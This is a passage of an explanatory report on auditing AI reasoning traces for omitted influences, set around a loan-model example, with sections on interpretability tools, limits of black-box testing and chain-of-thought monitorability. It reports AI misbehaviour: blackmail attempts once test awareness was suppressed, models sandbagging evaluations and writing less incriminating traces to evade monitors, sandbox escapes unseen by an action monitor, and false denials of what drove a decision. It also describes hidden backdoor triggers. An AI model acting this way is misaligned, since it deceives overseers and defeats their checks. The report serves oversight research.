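Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a toy task in which a user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions above the request included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although descriptions of its activations did. The researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty. They then used the reconstructor to convert the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one position.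 This made the model give odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change.

An investigator could have found this influence by deleting the formula, because without it the model always gave an odd number. The edit adds evidence that the model used the information in the description. But the example is fragile, because the model's choice depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public service.

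For test awareness, the best evidence comes from another way of reading activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model is ready to use at a given point. Leaving out a normalization step, it calculates

word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the network. J is a table of how small changes in those activations affect the final layer, at the same point in the text or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. W converts the final layer's activations into a score for each word. The averaging picks out the words that the activations tend to make the model say, even if those words don't come up in this text.

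The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six versions of the blackmail scenario, 30 times each. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early on. In its written reasoning, the model called the scenario a test 71% of the time, and it never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the activation patterns for 28 such words and word fragments, the model called the scenario a test only 3% of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

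This is good evidence that recognizing a test can change what a model does. It doesn't establish that unstated awareness had the same effect in Opus 4.6, because Sonnet usually stated its suspicion and the researchers removed stated and unstated suspicion together. Sonnet still declined to blackmail in 93% of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds, so its suspicion was only one reason for behaving well.

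Sometimes a striking readout has no visible effect. When the researchers made Sonnet begin its reply by choosing an option it normally rejected, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. An investigator who saw only the readout might have predicted an objection.

### Computation that the readout misses

The paper's title refers to a theory that a small part of the human brain's activity enters a shared "workspace" that supports speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest runs automatically. The researchers argue that language models have something similar. The patterns their lens identifies account for at most about 10% of the variation in activations but strongly affect some kinds of reasoning. For example, when Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in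 the readout. Replacing its pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Other computations don't depend on these patterns. The researchers gave Claude short passages with different tasks that required the same fact. In one experiment, the fact was the passage's language, and they swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". In another, it was the number of characters in a line, and they swapped the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties.

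| Task | Fact in the readout? | Did the swap change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage, breaking lines at the same length | Almost never | No |

When Claude continued the Spanish passage, "Spanish" was in the readout, but swapping it for "French" didn't stop the model from writing in Spanish. The language obviously influenced the continuation, so the model must have relied on some other representation of it. An intervention that changes nothing therefore shows only that the model didn't need that particular representation. Similarly, if a model says it considered an applicant's debts, and suppressing the pattern for them leaves its loan decision unchanged, it may still have used the debts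 in another form.

The line-breaking task shows a bigger problem for detecting omissions. The model tracked the line length well enough to break lines in the right place, but the length almost never appeared in the lens readout. It appeared only when a question required the model to state the length or reason with it. Someone relying on the lens would have missed an influence on the output that the model could easily report when asked.

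A natural language autoencoder might do better, because it is trained to reconstruct the whole activation. But its reward depends most on capturing whatever accounts for most of the variation, and a line count may account for very little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behavior someone has trained into it. They say it is unclear how much this limits their method.

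A simpler limitation is that the lens reads only single words from the model's vocabulary. A concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two entries, and some concepts may not appear recognizably at all. For these reasons, the researchers do not claim that monitoring the readout is enough. They warn that a harmful behavior could become so well practiced that it no longer passes through the workspace. A bank's model could conceivably learn to mark down certain names without using the workspace, though nobody has shown that such a bias works like line breaking.

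### How much guessing remains

An experiment on the Claude model that exploited reward-model biases gives a rough measure of how much these tools help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the model and try to identify the motive behind its odd habits. According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations. The autoencoder clearly helped, but agents using it still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

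In a typical success, the agent first got the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read the descriptions at that point. The descriptions linked the habit to known biases in reward models, but they didn't help agents find significantly more habits. So the method was better at explaining behavior that already looked odd than at finding it, and a loan rejection with a sensible trace wouldn't look odd.

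An investigator also has to choose where to look. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens, or small pieces of text, for every token it describes, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover transcripts much longer than that. The Jacobian lens needs far less compute, but someone has to interpret the list of words it produces at every layer and position.

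Combining interpretability methods can narrow the search for an explanation, because researchers can use one method to find a specific candidate and another to check it. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An autoencoder's descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that figure. An attribution graph supported this, as the earlier answer contributed more strongly than the tool's result.

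An auditor could use the same approach on the bank's model if its parameters were available. If descriptions taken just before the rejection repeatedly mentioned Samira Haddad's name, the auditor would have a good reason to test the name before her postcode or the order of the fields. The auditor would still need a paired-input test to find out whether the name affected the decision, and should run that test even if the descriptions never mentioned it.

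## Which omissions cannot be detected in principle?

Suppose an auditor varies Samira Haddad's name, her postcode and every other factor that anyone suggests, and the bank model's decision never changes. The trace may be complete, or it may omit an influence that the auditor's tests can't detect.

An omitted influence can be undetectable in three senses. An evidence limit applies when no amount of the kind of data the auditor may collect could reveal the omission. A computation limit applies when some test would reveal it, but no feasible procedure can find that test. A budget limit applies when ordinary testing would eventually reveal it, but nobody can afford enough testing; this is the only one of the three limits that more money removes.

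### Identical responses get identical verdicts

Let I be the set of experiments that an auditor may run on a model, such as changing a name in the prompt or deleting a sentence from the trace. Mohammad and colleagues define a model's intervention-response profile, R(M), as the list of all the experiments in I with the model's response to each. A detector is any rule g that turns this profile into a score:

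score of M = g(R(M))

Suppose that M₁ has a faithful trace, that the trace of M₂ merely accompanies its answer, and that both models have the same response profile, R(M₁) = R(M₂). Then any rule g applied to the profile gives the same output for both models, g(R(M₁)) = g(R(M₂)), so neither a more sophisticated rule nor repeating the experiments can distinguish them. If responses vary from run to run, the profile can record the probability of each response, and the argument still holds.

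The proof holds however the two models differ, so it also covers a pair in which one model's trace is complete and the other's has an omission. In an invented example, a bank has two loan models, neither of which uses the applicant's name. The bank starts every prompt with an instruction to lend cautiously, which the auditor is not allowed to change. Model A rejects anyone who has missed payments. Model B does the same, but only when the instruction is present. Both give missed payments as the only reason for a rejection, which is complete for Model A but omits the instruction's role in Model B.

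| Experiment | Permitted? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the file unchanged | Yes | Rejects | Rejects |
| Change the name | Yes | Rejects | Rejects |
| Clean up the payment record | Yes | Approves | Approves |
| Remove the bank's instruction | No | Rejects | Approves |

Model B's trace omits the instruction, while Model A's omits nothing. The models produce the same results in every permitted experiment, so any detector that relies on those experiments must give both traces the same verdict, and it will be wrong about one of them. The experiment in the last row would distinguish the models.

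The theorem is conditional on two models having identical profiles, and it doesn't show that any two real models do. It also applies only to a particular set of permitted experiments. Adding experiments can distinguish models that looked the same, but it can't make different profiles identical. Mohammad and colleagues therefore suggest using a wider range of interventions or access to the model's internal states.

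### Testing more widely and looking inside

A similar argument applies to tests of alignment, which check whether a model has the intended goals and values. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) assumes that the evaluator sees the model in only a finite set of situations, that models can respond to signs that they are being evaluated, and that some pair of models behaves identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the tests can't distinguish the two models in that pair.

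The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, while the second mainly explains why such pairs are plausible. Santos-Grueiro calls the result a conditional limit rather than a universal impossibility, and supports it with a small Llama model trained to comply when the prompt contains explicit signs of an evaluation. The model's behavior diverged when the prompt only implied an evaluation.

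This limit is easier to overcome than the one in the loan example, because the two models behave differently somewhere that an evaluator might be able to look. A bank's model might, for instance, acknowledge the role of a name only in files that look like tests. Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound on such differences:

V ≤ √(2 × information)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome between testing and live use. "Information" is how much the model's input reveals about whether it is being tested or used live, measured in natural-log units and assuming both are equally likely. If the information is 0.02, the rate of omissions can differ by at most 20 percentage points between the two. If the model can tell for certain, the information is about 0.69 and the bound exceeds 1, so it places no limit on the difference. Auditors can therefore learn more by testing on files that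 closely resemble live ones, or on live files themselves.

Looking inside the model adds evidence but may not settle which explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many questions about a model's internal workings are not identifiable, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed that several explanations can fit the same network, using networks small enough to enumerate the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of the network could compute the function on their own, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. Two candidate algorithms also matched the network perfectly.

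These results concern mechanisms, but an auditor can often ask a simpler question, such as whether changing a name changes a decision. That question has a definite answer even if several accounts of the computation in between fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that the effect of a fully specified intervention is identifiable, but the claim that the mechanism resides in one component may not be.

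### An influence present in every input

The loan example illustrates an evidence limit. The instruction affects every decision, but every input contains it, so the auditor cannot compare decisions made with and without it. Similarly, in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, an auditor who could change the résumés but not the details about the company would have found that names affected decisions, but not that this effect depended on the company details.

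An auditor who could edit the whole prompt would no longer face this limit, unless the constant influence lay in the model's parameters, for example because the developer had trained the model to be strict with borrowers. The auditor would then need a second version of the model, such as a copy saved before that training.

A trace can't reasonably include every constant influence, since everything a model writes depends on its training. But a loan applicant might want to know that the bank had told the model to be cautious, particularly if the bank advertises generous lending.

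### Two causes that are each enough

Another kind of omission can survive a test of the right factor. In the original loan example, the model rejected Samira Haddad only because she had both missed payments and the wrong name. Compare this with a rule under which either is enough:

| Payment record | Name | Either cause is enough | Both causes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Haddad | Reject | Reject |
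| Clean | Haddad | Reject | Approve |
| Missed payments | Clark | Reject | Approve |
| Clean | Clark | Approve | Approve |

Suppose the auditor starts from the applicant's actual file, in the top row, and changes one thing at a time. If the denial requires both causes, either change leads to an approval, and the auditor finds both influences. If either cause is enough for a denial, neither change has any effect, so the auditor finds no influence, not even that of the missed payments the trace cites.

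An auditor who starts from Emily Clark's clean file, in the bottom row, gets the opposite result. Adding either cause reveals a rule under which one is enough, but no single change reveals a rule that needs both. A cause that acts only in combination can therefore be easy to find when investigating a particular rejection but hard to find in a general audit that starts from ordinary, approved files.

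The omission matters to the applicant even though the missed payments were enough to reject her. After reading that they were the reason, she might pay on time for some years and apply again, and the model could then reject her because of her name. The auditor could use her second application to test whether her name affects the model's decision.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem in a tiny network. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output. This evidence is consistent with a mechanism that uses A alone, B alone or both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple.

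Switching a unit on is more informative than switching it off. If the input is off and a researcher forces A on, the output turns on, so B can't be the only unit that matters. Forcing B on shows in the same way that A isn't the only one. Similarly, an auditor can add the suspected causes one by one to a clean file, as well as removing them from the rejected file.

Both cases are budget limits if the auditor can choose the starting file and change several details at once. Four files are enough to test every combination of two known causes, but when the causes are unknown, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. If the auditor can only make single changes to one file, the case with two sufficient causes becomes an evidence limit.

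Access to activations might reduce the search. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that strengthens or weakens a concept in a model's activations and measures how the model's predictions change. The method often found substantial bias where tests of inputs and outputs had found little. But the auditor still has to choose the concept, and the method might miss a concept that affects predictions only in combination with another.

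More access doesn't always lead to more discoveries, either. *AuditBench* (2026) compares tools for finding behaviors that researchers have hidden in models, and its best results came from tools that used only the models' outputs. Tools that read activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one type of model and made little difference on another. Averaged over all tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. The tools were tested on general searches for hidden behavior, not on traces, so they may rank differently for omissions.

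### A trigger that almost never occurs

An influence may also be present in so few inputs that the auditor never encounters it. If a trigger occurs in a share ε of cases, the chance that m random trials all miss it is

(1 − ε)^m

With a trigger rate of ε = 0.001 and m = 3,000 random trials, the chance of missing the trigger is just under 5%. An auditor who sees no event in those trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that ln(1/η)/ε trials are enough to keep the chance of missing the trigger below η. For a 0.1% trigger, 95% confidence takes 2,996 trials and 99% takes 4,606.

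At a bank that handles a million applications a year, even a rate of 0.1% would affect 1,000 applicants. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials.

This is a budget limit, but the cost of running the model may not be the main obstacle. If each trial compares two versions of an application, three million trials require six million responses, which would cost about $9,000 at the average price in the loan audit by Arcuschin and colleagues. Obtaining three million realistic applications would probably be harder. The auditor would also need a candidate influence to vary in each pair and a reliable way to recognize an omission.

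The bound applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Suppose a trigger appears in one in 10,000 of the bank's test files but in one in 20 live files. An auditor who tries 3,000 test files has a 26% chance of encountering the trigger, compared with over 99% for an auditor who tries 100 live files.

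Choosing each query based on earlier results may not help. Srivastava considers triggers scattered so irregularly that every new query has the same chance of hitting one, whatever the auditor has already learned. The chance of finding a trigger in m queries is then at most m × ε. Srivastava acknowledges that this is a worst case and doesn't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. Real triggers may well follow a theme, such as a type of employer, and the auditor could then use one strange decision to choose where to look next.

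Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden triggers cannot be detected by any efficient test of a model's outputs. This limit is computational, and a record of the live inputs that activate the triggers would expose them.

An auditor with permission to retrain the model can also try the method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which brings out a hidden behavior by training a limited number of the model's parameters on similar examples. The auditor doesn't have to find the trigger, but does have to guess the behavior well enough to collect examples of it. The method doesn't recover the context that normally triggers the behavior, so it could suggest that a model sometimes penalizes certain applicants without showing when. Its false positive and false negative rates are unknown.

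### A factor with no ready description

Some influences are hard to put into words. A model might respond to a mixture of sentence length, punctuation and word choice that has no common name. An auditor or a second model is unlikely to propose this mixture as an influence, and the audited model may be unable to describe it.

Dialect is a partial example. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares how models respond to different signs that a user is Black, including African American Vernacular English. When asked to infer the user's race from text in this dialect, the model OLMo-2 never answered "Black". Yet the dialect changed OLMo-2's behavior more than any other tested model's, with ratios between Black and white users of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on three tasks.

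The differences are modest and don't prove that OLMo-2 had no internal representation of race, but they suggest that the way a person writes can influence a model without the model explicitly concluding anything about who they are. In such a case, an accurate explanation in the trace would have to mention the wording itself rather than "the user is Black".

Dialect is a factor that researchers can name. To test for one they can't name, an auditor could have another model rewrite many cover letters in a uniform style and check whether the decisions changed. If they did, something in the original style mattered, and narrower rewrites might isolate it. However, the rewriting model could also change the content by accident, as happened when edits that lengthened résumés added accomplishments.

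An omitted influence usually goes undetected because the auditor can test only a limited number of changes to the text, and the right change would reveal the influence. Access to the model's activations could help the auditor find a pattern to strengthen or suppress without having to describe it. But finding the pattern wouldn't be enough to explain it to an applicant.

### Do false steps escape these limits?

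The indistinguishability theorem also applies to false steps. Mohammad and colleagues state it for mechanisms that use the trace and mechanisms that don't, the two kinds that edit tests are meant to tell apart.

Models C and D both write a trace that gives the third side of a triangle as 13 cm. C reads this figure from its own text and adds up the sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If someone deletes or changes the figure, C recalculates it and still answers 30 cm. D does the whole calculation internally and never reads the figure. Both models give the same answer after every edit, so the step counts as idle in both, even though C used it in the original run.

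The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may ignore a step that it wrote but follow an edited version, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results suggested. An investigator with access to activations might distinguish C from D by changing the model's internal representation of the 13 without changing the text.

Some of the other hard cases apply to stated steps too. Two lines of a trace can each be enough to support the answer, so deleting either one alone doesn't change the answer. A step might also affect the answer only in combination with another step, or only in rare runs.

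But two of the cases are easier to handle. A sentence that appears in every trace can still be tested, because an experimenter who can edit traces can delete it. And a stated step is already described in words, so nobody has to invent a description. Both advantages depend on seeing and editing the trace, which developers of many commercial models don't allow.

### A finite list and an open one

An investigator can finish searching a trace for misrepresentation. A trace with 13 steps takes 13 checks, or 8,192 to test every combination of kept and deleted steps.

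To confirm that a trace contains no omission, the investigator has to show that nothing outside it influenced the answer. Finding one such influence would disprove this, but an investigator who finds none, however many candidates they test, can't rule out one they haven't tested.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* tries to avoid listing candidates by treating an omission as a direct path from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the trace. In principle, a researcher could measure how much information takes that path without knowing what the information is. The approach suits a hint that changes the answer but leaves the trace almost unchanged, and is less suitable for the shopkeeper example, where most of the professor's influence passed through the trace.

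An auditor can also test many factors at once without naming them. If the trace cites only missed payments, the auditor could keep Samira Haddad's payment record, replace everything else in her file with details from other applicants, and repeat this 3,000 times. If the model rejected every version, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the unmentioned details would change the decision in fewer than about 0.1% of files made this way. The test covers factors that have no name, as well as combinations of details.

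The conclusion would be useful, but it wouldn't cover the bank's instruction, which is the same in every version, or kinds of applicant missing from the sample. It also wouldn't cover a name that is enough by itself to cause a rejection, because the missed payments would cause one anyway.

Few real traces would pass such a strict test, because a large enough income might well outweigh two missed payments. A changed decision would prove that some unmentioned detail mattered, but the auditor would still have to find out which one and whether the trace should have included it.

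### What a denial makes testable

If a trace includes the statement "the name played no part" instead of just leaving the name out, an investigator can test that claim by changing the name. The claim is false if doing so reliably changes the decision.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment that could serve as such a check. The researchers compared models' responses to scenarios with and without information about race and gender. The responses differed by an average of 3.85 logits for GPT-4.1 and 1.34 for a small Qwen model. On this log-odds scale, a shift of 3.85 would move a probability from 50% to 98%, and a shift of 1.34 would move it from 50% to 79%.

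These averages count shifts in either direction, and removing any detail from a prompt may change a model's response somewhat, so a comparison with removing irrelevant details would help. A separate analysis provides better evidence. It found that both models responded systematically more favorably to some demographic groups. If either model had claimed that race and gender had no effect, the claim would have been false for these scenarios as a whole, though not necessarily for each one.

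A model's denial that a factor influenced its answer can pass one test and fail another that seems to measure the same thing. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) presents models with moral dilemmas and varies how the prompt conveys a person's gender, race or ethnicity. It measures the percentage of answers that shift toward the person minus the percentage that shift away, averaged over eight groups. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the result was −0.4 points when the prompt used an explicit label and −5.8 when it used a name. An auditor who used only labels to test the claim "ethnicity played no part" might have accepted it.

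Names also carry information about age, class and nationality, so the larger figure may not be due to ethnicity or gender alone. "The name played no part" is a better claim to test than "ethnicity played no part", because it specifies what the auditor should change.

A test can fail to expose a false denial, even a precise one. If the missed payments and the name are each enough for a rejection, changing the name in the original file won't expose a false denial that the name mattered, but changing it in a file with a clean payment record will. A blanket denial such as "nothing else affected the decision" adds little, because it is again a universal negative.

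Models may also avoid a direct denial by giving a different reason. When Hao and colleagues asked why Einstein was missing from a list, the models often replied that they had wanted scientists from a range of fields. A researcher could test this reply too, by leaving the inserted reason in the trace and asking for five physicists. If the model still left Einstein out, the wish for a range of fields couldn't explain the omission.

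Hao and colleagues also report that activation patterns associated with deception and sycophancy were strong while the models wrote these explanations. Such patterns might eventually help identify false denials, but a detector based on them would need to be tested against a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that classifiers could predict whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model, but did not do significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. A detector of false denials would have to outperform a similar control and also distinguish false denials from true ones on the same subject.

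The filter that Arcuschin and colleagues used can drop a factor because the traces contain a denial that it mattered. That makes sense when looking for influences the traces don't mention, but a bank's auditor should test the denied factors first, because the traces already identify them as candidates.

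## Can unwritten reasoning be limited when it cannot be found?

An auditor who can't test every possible influence may still be able to set an upper limit on how much reasoning a model did without writing it down. If a model completes a task that needs more computation than it can do internally, it must have done some of the work while writing its trace. The auditor can conclude this without identifying any candidate influences.

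### When the answer needs the trace

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues distinguished between tasks a model can do without its trace, where the text may be a post-hoc rationalization, and tasks that require the trace, where the text is part of the computation. As Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues recount in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Emmons and colleagues argued that earlier failures to detect an influence came from tasks that didn't require a trace. When Emmons and colleagues tested tasks that did, the traces exposed the model almost every time.

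The argument compares a model's accuracy with and without a written trace. Suppose a bank's model has to work out, from five years of account statements, the largest payment that Samira Haddad could have afforded every month. An auditor tests the model on similar questions. It gets 1% right when it must answer immediately, without a trace, and 90% right when it can write one. To choose the correct figure first and justify it afterwards, the model would have had to work out the figure without a trace, and the first measurement shows that it almost never did. Nearly all of the correct answers therefore depended on something the model did while writing.

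Even so, the model may have done the easier parts of the work internally, and the text need not describe the rest, since meaningless filler also improves some newer models' answers. The argument is also hard to apply to a yes-or-no decision. A model that has to approve or reject a loan without writing a trace first will often give the same verdict as it would after a long one, if only by chance, so the auditor can't show that it needed the trace.

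### A bias needs almost no computation

Suppose the bank's model writes out the whole affordability calculation correctly and then applies a slightly larger safety margin to Samira Haddad than to Emily Clark. Even if the calculation takes pages, the adjustment takes almost no computation, and the model can make it without writing it down.

Bürger and colleagues looked for omissions of this kind in traces that the model demonstrably needed. In their main experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B read patient records with 22 details, such as age and laboratory results, and chose among 10 thyroid conditions. The researchers removed one detail at a time and sampled at least 1,000 traces with and without it. They then calculated

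minimum share influenced = (p − q) / p

where p is the rate of correct diagnoses with the detail and q is the rate without it. If the model is right in 50% of runs when the record includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, then sex influenced at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%. The true share could be higher, because sex may also have influenced answers that the model would have got right anyway.

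The researchers kept only cases where the detail raised the rate by more than 8 percentage points and where the model, when answering immediately, gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and a field labeled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either as a reason, according to a model whose judgments matched the researchers' labels about 95% of the time. On a second medical task, with 48 possible diagnoses, the traces also tended to omit the influence of sex and age.

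These influences led to correct diagnoses, and a doctor might well want the model to use them. But the model still omitted them, and it could presumably also omit a harmful influence of similar size.

Another experiment tested whether the model had applied the detail separately from its written reasoning, as in the safety margin example. The researchers took traces written without the detail, stopped each one where the model had settled on an answer, and added the detail to the record while keeping the trace and its activations fixed. Adding the detail at that point produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning, as the professor's remark did in the shopkeeper example. The detail shaped the trace that the model relied on, but did not appear in it as a reason.

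Bürger and colleagues suggest a narrower version of the argument, in which they expect a trace to reveal an influence if the model needs a long run of steps, devoted mainly to that influence, to handle it. Emmons and colleagues' tasks very likely met this condition, which would explain why the two groups got such different results. This is still a hypothesis, and the new experiments covered only models with up to 31 billion parameters.

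If the hypothesis is right, the bank's auditor could rule out some omissions. The model could hardly estimate each applicant's lifetime value to the bank from thousands of transactions without leaving signs of it in the trace. But it could still rate an applicant lower because of their name without the trace showing it.

### How much can models do without a trace?

The argument rules out more unwritten reasoning when a model can do less internally. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability on 43 benchmarks. It estimates a time horizon, the time a person typically takes to do a task that the model gets right half the time without a trace. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

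OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went far beyond that trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested it on math problems, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. The AISI figures in this table come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate test on a wider range of tasks.

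| Test | Model | Length of task without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, 43 benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | About 3 minutes |
| AISI, math | Best model before Astra | About 6 minutes |
| AISI, math | Astra | About 40 minutes |
| *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* | Astra | Probably 15–40 minutes |

The last estimate is rough, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

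Every earlier model that AISI tested would therefore have needed a trace to solve a 20-minute math problem, but Astra probably would not. Much longer tasks still seem to require one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar argument. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk of the model evading monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

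A time horizon is a poor substitute for testing the task itself. A model that succeeds half the time on three-minute tasks will also succeed at some ten-minute ones. A task that takes a person an hour may also require no work from the model if it has memorized the answer. Bürger and colleagues' threshold of 1% on the actual question is a much safer standard.

The measurement also depends on the model trying its best. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so without its monitors noticing. If a model did this without being told to when answering without a trace, the auditor would underestimate its ability and wrongly conclude that it needed the trace. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra does this uninstructed.

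### More computation between written words

Part of the increase seems to come from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how different stages of development affect a model's ability to reason without a trace. Models with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training, reasoned better without a trace, as did models with some changes to their architecture. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. Developers want lower perplexity, so if the link is causal, their progress will weaken the necessity argument even if nobody intends it to.

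An ordinary language model passes each piece of text through its layers once before it writes the next piece, which limits how many steps of computation can follow one another before it has to write something. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, raises that limit by passing through some of its layers repeatedly, so more of its reasoning could happen where nobody can read it. For example, a hypothetical model with 60 layers that runs all of them four times would have 240 steps between written pieces instead of 60.

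In September, The Information reported that Astra uses this technique. Its use in Astra is limited, according to coverage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, worried that developers would scale it up until a model reasoned almost entirely without text. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that several experts were less concerned about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique.

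Whether recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor is disputed. The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident its architectural changes had not caused the decline in monitorability, and that OpenAI linked the decline to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. The architecture could still have contributed, because OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes increase this ability. OpenAI's claim and the study's finding could both be true if Astra's loops are too limited to have much effect.

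### Can a model choose what to leave out?

A model that needs its trace might still be able to choose what goes into it. It could then write down the calculation it needs and leave out the calculation's purpose. Evidence that models lack this control would therefore support the necessity argument.

In March 2026, the evidence was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. Among the leading models, compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Models often remarked in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the research paper on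 this test, includes an example in which a model was told to reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions of this kind 5% of the time.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined as models reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. The tests used harmless instructions from a user, and OpenAI acknowledged that a better test would involve a model with its own reasons for hiding something.

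By September, OpenAI's assessment had changed. It reported that Astra had more control over its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack quotes the company as saying that Astra's traces were shorter, often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and were more often empty or nearly empty. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

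OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on reading the traces, a model that writes less incriminating text would also receive fewer of them.

It is unclear how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, affects a model's control over its trace. In the March study, it cut control by more than a factor of ten in one small model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on math. That result is not strong evidence about the largest models. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text written by other models.

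AISI's December findings are consistent with OpenAI's later ones. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. This fits the narrower version of the necessity argument, since a model has many chances to include the content by mistake in a long piece of reasoning. AISI gave no figure for how often models leave content out without being told to.

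An overseer who can't rely on the trace can still monitor the model's actions, but AISI found that this can fail too. It had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards, and it still refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so longer tasks were again harder to hide.

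### Training for more informative traces

Developers could also try to make models write more informative traces. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reward a trace for how much it reveals about the model's output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for a trace is

reward = (1 / length of output) × [ln p(output given its own trace) − ln(average of p(output given each trace))]

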